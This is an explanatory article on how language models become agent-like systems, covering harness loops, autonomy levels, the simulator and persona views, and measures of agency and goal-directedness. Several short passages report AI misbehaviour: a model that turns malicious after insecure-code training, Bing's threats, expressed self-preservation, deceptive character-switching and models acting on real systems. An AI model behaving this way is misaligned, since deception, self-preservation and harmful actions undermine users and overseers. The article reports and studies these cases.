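# Agent-like behaviour in language models: tools, memory, iterative reasoning and the evidence on autonomy

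## How a language model becomes an agent-like system

A large language model is a program that predicts the next fragment, or token, of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and usually train it further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Given a text, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. Surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer token by token. An agent-like system is a language model with a task and some means of working on it, such as tools, stored notes, repeated rounds of reasoning or a plan. It works within limits that people set in advance. Organisations use such systems to write code, answer customers and search their own documents. Most people call them AI agents, although there is no generally agreed definition of the term.

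*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) notes that people sometimes, confusingly, say "large language model" when they mean the whole application built around one. The distinction between the model and the application matters because much of what looks like agency in these systems depends on code that contains no language model.

### The model and the harness

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Each call takes in text and produces text, and the next call starts from the same fixed program. A chat seems continuous only because the application resends the whole earlier conversation with every new message. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account in one call, and it must hold both the input and the answer.

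van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, describe two failures that go with this design. A model that plays a board game against itself may make pieces appear and disappear between moves, because nothing outside the text records the position. And a model may write a correct algorithm for a problem and then go wrong when it has to carry out the same algorithm step by step, a mismatch that researchers call the knowing-doing gap. The studies behind both observations date from 2024 and 2025, so they tested older models than today's. The remedy is of more lasting interest. Ordinary code tracks the value of a variable without trouble, so a program can take the algorithm that the model wrote, run it in an interpreter and send the result back to the model.

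The code that does this kind of work is the harness. van Duijn and colleagues reduce the construction to one line:

**Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness**

The harness builds the model's input, reads its output, runs external tools, saves anything needed for the next call, and calls the model again. Most writers use one word for all of this code, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes the harness, which runs the cycle, from a "scaffold", which adds particular tools and modules such as memory.

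To give a model tools, the harness lists their names and arguments in the model's input. The model can then produce a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The call might specify a search, a command for the computer, or a request to an API (an interface through which one program uses another). The harness, not the model, recognises the call and executes it. If the harness provides no tool for sending mail, even a correctly formatted request to send mail has no effect. The set of actions that the harness allows is the system's action space.

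Memory works in much the same way. A memory buffer is stored text from earlier steps or sessions, and it affects the model only when the harness puts it back into the context window.

### The loop

With these parts in place, the core of an agent-like system fits into a few lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool list, task]
repeat at most N times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
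    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    result = execute(tool call)
    add result to history
stop and report that the limit was reached
```

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same loop in OpenAI's commercial coding agent, Codex. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before first calling the model, Codex assembles general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The tools include ones for running commands on the computer, updating a plan and searching the web. The model's first output contains some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command to print the README file. Codex runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the history, and sends everything to the model again.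 This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call, such as a report that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.

Planning and self-reflection need no special mechanism in the model. Codex's plan tool takes a written plan as its argument, so the plan joins the history like any other tool call, and the model can read it in the next round. In self-reflection, the model criticises its own earlier output and then revises it. The harness does this by calling the model once more with a different instruction.

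Because the model keeps nothing between rounds, Codex sends the full history every time. If each round adds about *k* tokens, round *n* sends *nk* tokens, and *N* rounds together send *kN*(*N* + 1)/2. After 100 rounds of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million. Bolin concedes that the traffic grows quadratically. The computation grows only about linearly, because the server can reuse its earlier work as long as the new input begins with exactly the old one. Codex therefore avoids editing the history. If the user moves to another folder halfway through, Codex appends a message about the move and leaves the earlier message as it was.

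A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the history eventually approaches the limit of the context window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. The model's later outputs depend on that version, even if it is a poor one.

In the pseudocode, the loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or when the rounds run out. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, recommends such a cap to keep control, along with pauses at which a person can comment. Adding one line before the execution step to ask a human to approve the tool call would make a very different system, even with the same model and tools. That line would change the system's autonomy, a word Reid and colleagues use to mean the degree to which a system can choose and carry out actions independently. Several scales exist for measuring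 autonomy.

Reid and colleagues call harness and scaffold necessary but not sufficient, and credit much of the recent progress to training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Developers use this method to make models better at multi-step planning and tool calls. It suits software particularly well because tests expose errors quickly. Reid and colleagues see the weakest results where no quick check exists, as in legal work or long-range planning. The usual measure of what harness and training achieve together is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

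### Who chooses the next step

A harness can also call a model many times without letting the model's outputs determine which step comes next. Anthropic introduced the now common terms for this difference. In a workflow, the programmer fixes the order of model calls and tool uses in code, whereas in an agent the model's outputs determine the order during the run. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* makes almost the same distinction and adds that the developer of a workflow splits the task into steps before anything runs.

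Either a workflow or an agent could handle customer service messages. A workflow might use one model call to classify each message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and then pass it to one of three further prompts. An agent would have tools for reading customer records, looking up orders and issuing refunds, and the model's outputs would determine which tools it used and in what order, with no sequence set in advance. For example, it might look up an order, find that the parcel never left the warehouse, and not use the refund tool.

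Reid and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, holding that the loop of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from a workflow or a single prompt. This is a little too simple, because some workflows loop too. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, one model call writes a text, a second criticises it, and the two steps repeat. Anthropic counts this as a workflow because the order never varies. The two accounts are compatible if the loop has to contain real actions whose results can change which action follows.

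Another of Anthropic's patterns is closer to the border between workflows and agents. A central model call divides a job into subtasks and passes them to other calls, for example when a change to a program affects an unknown number of files. The programmer fixes the overall scheme, but the model's output determines the number and content of the subtasks. Anthropic classifies this pattern as a workflow, but could reasonably have classified it as an agent.

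The same difficulty affects the formula from the Leiden textbook. Van Duijn and colleagues give tree of thoughts, a method for puzzles such as reaching 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, as one example of a harness. The model proposes next moves and scores them, and a conventional search algorithm decides which branch to follow and when to turn back. This system is a language model plus a harness, but the algorithm controls the search. So the formula lists the parts of an agent without specifying how they must work together. The textbook gives the missing condition in its separate definition of an agent, as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts its further actions to them.

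Anthropic advises developers to prefer the simplest design that works, which for many applications is one well-prepared model call. Workflows are predictable, so they suit tasks with known steps. When the number of steps can't be foreseen, an agent is a better fit, though agents cost more and early mistakes can compound. This advice suggests that more agency does not automatically improve a system. It is based on the practical experience of a company that sells the models and has watched its customers build with them, and the guide offers no controlled comparison of workflows and agents.

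### A ladder of six levels

Researchers who use language models to simulate people wanted a finer scale than the division between workflows and agents. In June 2025, Jennifer Haase and Sebastian Pokutta proposed one with six levels for social science.

| Level | Name | What it adds | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool | Text in, text out | Summarising literature, labelling interview answers |
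| 1 | Role | A persona in the prompt | Imitating personality types or preferences |
| 2 | Agent-like system | Splitting up a task; memory, tools and repeated reasoning where needed | Repeating experiments, simulating survey answers |
| 3 | Agent | Lasting memory, planning, action on outside systems | Running experiments |
| 4 | Multi-agent system | Several agents that coordinate | Debates, shared tasks |
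| 5 | Adaptive society | A population that organises itself | Social networks, spread of opinions |

Level 1 is the role simulator, a language model prompted to answer as a given person or character. It has no task to carry out and no means of acting. Agent-like behaviour begins at level 2.

A shared office mailbox illustrates the first four levels. At level 0, a clerk pastes a customer's complaint into the program and gets back a summary or a draft reply. At level 1, the prompt also tells the model to answer patiently, as a complaints officer. This changes the draft's tone, and perhaps how much it concedes, but the clerk still pastes in the complaint and sends the reply. At level 2, a harness fetches the message, looks up the order, has the model draft a reply, calls the model again to check the draft against the refund rules, and shows the result to the clerk. At level 3, the system monitors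 the mailbox continuously. It groups related messages, sends replies, records any refund it has offered, and returns to the thread a week later if the customer has not written.

Moving from level 0 to level 1 changes only the wording of the input. Level 2 adds code with access to the mail and the order records. Level 3 has much the same components as level 2 and differs mainly in how many steps run, and over how long a period, before a person looks at them.

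Haase and Pokutta connect level 3 with the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA), which the American military theorist John Boyd devised to describe combat. In the mailbox example, observing means reading incoming messages, orienting means relating them to the order and earlier correspondence, deciding means choosing a reply, and acting means sending it. At levels 0 and 1, the clerk does nearly all of this, and the model supplies some wording. At level 2, the system does the first two steps and proposes a decision, but the clerk makes the final choice. At level 3, the whole cycle runs without the clerk, and the customer's answer starts it again. The cycle is close to Reid and colleagues' loop of planning, acting and observing.

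### Where the ladder is unclear

The levels are not as clearly separated as the table suggests. Haase and Pokutta list session memory for the role level in their overview table but call the same level stateless in their text. Their examples of that level include a study in which simulated users of film and book recommendation sites have a memory module, and they also cite this study as an example of level 2.

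Tools cause a similar problem. The overview table puts tools and API access at level 3, but the text lists them at both level 2, alongside memory buffers and self-reflection, and level 3. Haase and Pokutta also write that level 2 systems lack interaction with an environment, which is hard to reconcile with calling an API. A model that can search the web and check its own answers could therefore be placed at either level. Many of the studies assigned to level 2 use little more than a prompt, which makes placement even harder.

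The lower levels rank a single system by its features, whereas level 4 counts systems. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many so-called multi-agent systems of language models lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Theirs is a position paper, but the point holds logically. Five role simulators that speak in a programmed order form a group even though none of them would reach level 2 alone, so a higher level need not include the lower ones.

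Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and Pokutta still use the six-level ladder in *Building Socially Grounded Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), but for a more specific purpose, to link each design choice to what a simulation can validly show. They argue that many supposed weaknesses of language models come from how people deploy them. For example, a model that starts afresh with every prompt cannot show how a habit or a friendship develops, because nothing carries over between exchanges. This is an argument from design, not an experimental result, but it gives people a more useful way to choose a system. Its level matters less to them than which features it has and whether the task depends on those features.

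Those features come in degrees, and designers combine them freely. Memory can last for one request or for years. A system can have access to a single search tool or an entire computer, and a person can approve every tool call or none. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands but start the next conversation with no record of them, while a companion chatbot may draw on years of notes about its user but have no tool that changes anything outside the chat. There is no good way to rank two such systems on a single scale.

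## The view that agents are characters played by a text predictor

On one influential view, a persona chatbot and a coding agent both consist of a program that continues text and a character who appears in that text. The coding agent's character has a task, and a harness executes some of its lines as commands. This gives the character more to do, but on this view the program that writes it is no more an agent than the chatbot's program is.

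The idea goes back to a September 2022 essay on the online forum LessWrong by a writer who uses the name Janus. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds presented it in an academic paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

### The simulator and its characters

Shanahan and colleagues start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer puts a dialogue prompt before the conversation. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges, laid out like a play script. When a user adds a question, the most plausible continuation is something the assistant in the script would write, so the model can produce it without wanting to help anyone.

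On this view, the simulator is the model together with the software that samples text from it and the user interface, and the characters are simulacra. Suppose a model continues a scene in which a detective wants to expose a crime and a murderer wants to hide it. If both goals were attributed to the model, it would have contradictory goals, and the next prompt might introduce a character who has neither. Each goal explains what one character does, so on this view it belongs to that character.

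Supporters of this view also argue that pre-training does not reward a base model for steering events, because the model predicts text that already exists and its output cannot change that text. A program that learns chess by playing, in contrast, is rewarded for the results of its moves. Prediction could still produce a model with its own goals, but supporters see no reason to assume that it has.

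Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one part in advance, because at any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out. This is how they explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for one in February 2023. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and computers that turn on people, and a conversation can drift towards those characters without anyone intending it.

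*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a small version of the idea on a generated encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. About a third of the simulated authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. No article named its author. A small neural network trained on these articles then produced new ones, of which 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

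The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another. Within each article, though, it tracked what the author believed, and this shaped the text. Andreas makes the same two claims about real language models, but says they track an author's beliefs only sometimes and approximately. For example, in 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit's value made the generated reviews favourable or hostile, depending on the value.

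Proponents of this view disagree about how literally to take the characters' minds. Andreas holds that a model simulating an agent has beliefs and goals in the same sense that a robot's planning software does. Shanahan and colleagues say only that a character can appear to have them.

### Twenty questions

The best-known argument for this view uses the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answers establish that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and is cheap. The player gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot says it was a key. The player then regenerates that last answer, and the chatbot says it was a spoon. Both objects fit all the earlier answers. If the chatbot had settled on a key at the start, it should have said key both times.

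The model instead produced each answer to fit the earlier ones. If a key, a spoon and a coin still fit, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two attempts at the final answer will name different objects 62% of the time. Different objects show that the conversation had not fixed one, but getting the same object twice does not show that it had, because the model may just give that object a very high probability.

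Shanahan and colleagues think the model never commits to one character, just as it never commits to one object. They offer this as a description of behaviour and take no position on whether anything inside the model represents the candidate characters.

Regenerating a chatbot's answer several times also helps distinguish kinds of false statement. If the chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary between attempts. A model whose training data ended before the 2022 football World Cup will consistently name France as champions, like a person who answers in good faith from outdated knowledge. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer may also answer any one buyer consistently, but it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so one person can expose the lies by playing both buyers.

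A language model can give consistent answers without having committed to a particular choice. In the twenty-questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark for language models, the model has to pick a secret word from a fixed list, and loses as soon as it contradicts itself. The automated player sometimes asks questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones, to test for contradictions. A model could win without ever having picked a word, as long as one word on the list still fits all its answers.

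### Writing the object down first

Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the shortcoming is easy to fix by having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue. In an agent-like system, the harness can first prompt the model to choose an object, then store the answer in a memory buffer that the player can't see and add it to the model's input on every later turn. If the player now regenerates the final answer, it will be the key again, unless the model misreads the stored answer. Regenerating the choice itself could still produce a spoon, but a person who restarted the game might also think of something else.

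Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that something like this note is necessary. Imagine two games with the same transcript so far, one in which the secret is a key and one in which it is a spoon. The player asks whether people eat with it. The correct answers differ, but a model that sees only the transcript has the same probabilities of answering yes in both games, so it cannot be reliably right in both. In symbols, the reply *y* depends only on the public history *H* and the new question *x*:

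*y* ~ π(· | *H*, *x*)

Adding a private note *m* to the input gives π(· | *H*, *x*, *m*), which can differ between the two games. Using a larger model does not remove the problem. The proof assumes that the secret can vary between games with the same transcript, so it does not apply to a model that always chooses a key or derives its object from the player's opening words by a fixed rule.

Baldelli and colleagues use a stricter test than regeneration. After some rounds of Hangman, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they ask the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they ask whether the word is a particular candidate that still fits. A player with a real secret would confirm one word and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, as did memory systems designed to retrieve facts from past conversation. Adding a private working memory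 restored consistency. Models that reason before answering may well choose a word in their hidden reasoning, but the chat interfaces discarded that reasoning before the next turn. The failure also affects practical uses such as medical training. In the same test on a model playing a patient for a medical student to diagnose, the patient had no fixed illness unless the model had private memory.

A defender of the simulator view can reply that the note is just more text and that the model still only predicts what comes next, which is correct as a description of the model. But the twenty-questions argument was meant to show that the model had not chosen an object before answering, and a note that records the object fixes the choice. The same applies to goals. Codex resends the user's request and any written plan in every round, so regenerating a step may produce a different command, but usually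 one that serves the same task. The test therefore supports the simulator view much less for agent-like systems than for plain chatbots.

### The Assistant as a selected character

The original account concerned base models, but today's products use models that have had much further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) update the account in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a vast range of personas, and that post-training then picks out and refines one of them, a character they call the Assistant. On this account, someone who uses Claude is dealing mainly with the Assistant.

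Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues give concerns how training in one area affects behaviour in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would behave that way, and someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways. If the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious, even though the code is the same. This fits their explanation, since writing insecure code on request is little evidence of a person's character.

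The persona account helps explain that contrast, which is hard to explain if the model just learned bad coding habits. However, it offered this explanation only after other researchers had published the results.

Studies of models' internal activity also support this view. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control character traits. Both prompts and training can shift these patterns, which suggests that training on bad examples works somewhat like a prompt that describes a bad character. Lu and colleagues found a related pattern that tracks how assistant-like a character is. This pattern already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect patterns left over from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for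 their account look stronger than it is.

### What a user is talking to

Even if the Assistant is a character, a user might be talking to any of several things. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the user is talking to a quasi-agent, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. He takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which philosophers call a thread.

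*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives reasons for rejecting the more obvious candidates, the model and the hardware. The model does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A provider may process successive turns on hardware in New York, Texas and California, with each machine serving many other users at the same time. A thread continues across these machines, and it continues even if a different model takes over halfway through.

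The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even the thread is too loosely connected, because only the transcript and the similarity of the model's weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. When a model processes a token, it computes internal vectors that later steps draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting the token after the 101st involves 64,000 such links to earlier positions, a much richer connection than the words alone. But the vectors follow from the text and the weights, so a server can delete them and compute them again. They also don't determine the object in twenty questions, because it still changes when the player regenerates the final answer, even though the vectors for the earlier conversation stay the same.

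Beckmann and Butlin also think that personas are more stable than the older simulator picture implies. They propose two further candidates for where a mind might be, a persona tied to a single conversation and a persona tied to the model. They do not choose between these and another candidate, the model as it runs in one conversation. The choice affects how we count agent-like systems, since ten copies of a coding agent working on ten projects could be ten quasi-agents or one persona at work in ten places.

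### Training on success

The argument from prediction does not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. It has trained randomly initialised networks to superhuman play at chess and Go without any human games. These networks had no characters to imitate, so any drive to win is their own. A language model trained this way might likewise acquire a disposition that no prompt assigned and no character in its training data had, such as a tendency to get tests to pass by any available means.

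Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and give an example. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character deceives anyone, because Bob honestly doesn't know and Alice never gets the question. The system as a whole still deceives, and its disposition to do so lies in how it switches between characters.

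They place this case between two extremes. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals.

They have two replies to the objection. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the model already has. The evidence for this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Second, a model that can already simulate many kinds of goal-directed people can easily do well in post-training by reusing that ability. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for several purposes instead of producing new limbs each time.

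Experiments by Marks and colleagues give mixed evidence for this view. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to set a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a very harmful one if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one version it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. A pure text predictor should favour neither outcome, and Marks and colleagues note that the model itself may have acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. But when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of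 a data file and completed the file, much as a base model might.

The coin experiment rules out the strictest version of the view, on which a trained model remains a neutral predictor, but the persona account remains a useful if incomplete guide. The second reply seems more persuasive for conversation, where a knowledgeable and decent person would score well, than for long technical tasks that reward only the result. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could weaken their first reply. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the account did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

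Shanahan and colleagues anticipated some of this. They allowed that reinforcement learning might break down the distinction between simulator and character, and cited evidence that training on human feedback can make chatbots express more desire for self-preservation. They replied that taking such statements literally is no less problematic after this training than before it. That is reasonable for what a chatbot writes, but it does not address dispositions that appear in a system's actions.

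### Played actions with real effects

Even if the view is right, and a system with access to a bank account is only playing a dishonest clerk, the money is still gone if the harness executes the clerk's transfers. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They add that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. A model can also mistake real surroundings for part of the fiction, and in 2026 models that had been told they were in a simulation acted on real systems.

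The view still offers an explanation of why a system behaves as it does. On this view, behaviour depends on the prompt, the conversation and the stories in the training data, so developers can test the explanation by changing these. When Tice and colleagues did so in 2026, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to include more stories about admirable AI systems.

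Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot acts for itself, with or without tools, but they note that AI researchers commonly use "agent" for any software that observes its environment and acts on it in a closed loop. A language model in a harness can meet that definition whether or not it is playing a character, though stricter formal tests of agency require more.

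## The view that the model and its software together are an agent

On the functional view, the agent is the whole system: the model, the harness, the tools and any stored notes. Its supporters judge agency by how the system responds to its surroundings, so they can leave open whether the model is playing a character. The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, computer scientists argued about which programs should count as agents, and later researchers turned some of their criteria into experiments and formulas.

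### Definitions from the 1990s

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field's theory and practice, lists four properties of an agent. An agent works without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It communicates with other agents or with people (social ability). It perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time (reactivity). It also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal (pro-activeness).

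By these criteria, a role simulator that answers one survey question has some social ability but little else. A coding agent such as Codex meets them much better. It reacts to the result of each command and runs commands that nobody listed in advance between the user's request and the final message. Its initiative is harder to judge because the goal came from the user.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions of an agent and found no general agreement. They tried several of them on a payroll program, which they thought should not count. One popular textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent, including the payroll program.

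Their own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The agenda can be one that a designer built in. The payroll program does not meet the definition because its output does not normally affect its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request is excluded for the same reasons, though one that corrected words as the user typed might qualify.

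This distinction is useful for language models. A model on its own is much like the payroll program, since it takes in text, produces text and stops. But when a harness executes the output as a command, the command can change a file, and the next input contains the result. Franklin and Graesser also point out that a subroutine of an agent need not be an agent itself, so the whole system can be an agent even if the model is not.

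A thermostat also qualifies as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which affects the temperature it senses next. They accept this as a risk of committing to any definition, and suggest adding requirements such as learning or planning to pick out more interesting kinds of agent.

### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. An ordinary thermostat fails the test, as does a rock that is the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

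Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it aims for only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, a mouse that has learned about the change should aim left. It should also aim left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side 75% of the time.

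Experimenters can also test what the mouse wants. If they give it the cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that changes one thing at a time, holds everything else fixed, and records what responds. Something counts as a decision if it responds to such changes but stops responding once it has no effects. They prove that the algorithm finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One of these is that agents always choose the best available option, which no language model does reliably. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

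The thermostat fails the test because it can't adapt. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different world would have produced different behaviour, but the program no longer adapts once training is over.

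A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but an agent-like system can receive text about a change while it is working, which may be enough for it to adapt.

### An archive button that deletes

An imaginary mailbox assistant shows how the test would work. The assistant can either archive each message the office has answered or leave it in the inbox. The office wants answered messages out of the inbox, but it cares more about keeping them.

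1. The experimenters choose what to track: the assistant's choice, what happens to the message, and whether the office gets what it wants.
2. They record normal behaviour over many messages. The archive button works, and the assistant archives nearly everything.
3. They change the button so that it deletes, and make sure that the system can find out. The tool's result might now read "message permanently removed", or a search of the archive might come back empty.
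4. They watch what happens to later messages. If the assistant now leaves them in the inbox, its behaviour depends on what the button does.
5. They repeat the change in a setting where the choice makes no difference. For example, they tell the assistant that another program saves every message and clears the inbox each night, whichever button it uses. A system that responds to consequences should now have no reason to avoid the button.

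The last step helps to rule out the possibility that a model passes just by reacting to certain words. Text about deletion is often cautious, so a model might avoid any button whose result contains the word "removed", even when nothing is at stake. Current models would probably pass step 4 if the tool's result mentioned deletion, but it is harder to predict whether they would pass step 5.

A script that archives every answered message fails at step 4, because it keeps pressing the button and destroys the office's records. The script and its programmer together would pass, as would the thermostat and its designers. If the button deleted messages but every report still described them as safe, a careful human clerk would keep pressing it too, so we could learn nothing about agency from a failure in that case.

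A language model can also be used as a role simulator. For example, an experimenter might prompt it to answer as a retired bus driver, ask whether the village should keep its bus route, and record the answer in a spreadsheet. If the council then decided to close the route unless most respondents supported it, but the prompt stayed the same, the model would give each answer with the same probability as before. It would not adapt to the council's decision, but neither would a real bus driver who hadn't heard about it.

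To make the test fair, the experimenter has to add the council's decision to the prompt. The simulated driver may then support the route more strongly, as a real one might, and return to the earlier level of support if the prompt also says that the council has already made up its mind. Under a literal reading of the test, the persona would then pass. It would still differ from the mailbox assistant, which gets the news through its own tool calls, because the persona gets it only if somebody writes it into the prompt. Kenton and colleagues require that a system can learn of the change, but not that it can find out for itself. Their test therefore separates agent-like systems from role simulators as researchers normally use them, but slightly rewording the prompt can blur the difference.

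### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no for each decision. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal improves predictions over random guessing:

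**MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(action) − log(1/n) ) ]**

Here *n* is the number of options at each choice, and *p_β*(action) is the probability an observer would assign to the system's actual choice, assuming the system pursues the goal with competence *β*. At *β* = 0 the observer expects random choices, and as *β* grows the observer expects the best option more often. The formula uses the *β* that best predicts the system's choices, so a system that pursues the goal clumsily can still score above zero. The sum runs over all the choices, and E averages over the system's behaviour.

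Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Scores add up over successive choices, so a mailbox assistant that handles ten messages can reach 6.9, and one that gets each message right 80% of the time scores about 1.9.

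The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for ideal routes through a grid of 40 squares. The score was 37.8 when the target was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because many more routes reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A system scores zero for a goal if it can't affect the outcome at all.

A high score does not show that a system would pass the causal test. The office's full goal is to clear answered messages from the inbox but above all not to lose them. While the archive button works, the fixed script always makes the best choice and gets the maximum score. After the change it always makes the worst choice and still gets the maximum, because under MEG consistent failure is equally good evidence of a connection with the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this. They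 also acknowledge the broader weakness that the score describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. Before the button changes, "clear the inbox at any cost" and "clear the inbox unless that loses messages" predict the same actions, and only a change like the one in step 3 can separate them.

MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the causal test. To use it, a modeller must first label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events, such as a single slip. Whether a situation contains an agent can depend on this labelling. MEG needs no such labels, but it requires someone to try out different behaviours in the environment, and the calculation may become intractable for large systems. For these reasons, they tested MEG only on small examples, none of which involved a language model.

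### Skill and effort in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did test language models, with a different measure. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not use the skill it has. They count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness, and define it as:

**goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)**

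A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its skills, even if those skills are poor, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose that random stacking produces a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill would allow 19 cm, and the model builds an 18 cm tower. Its score is 3/4.

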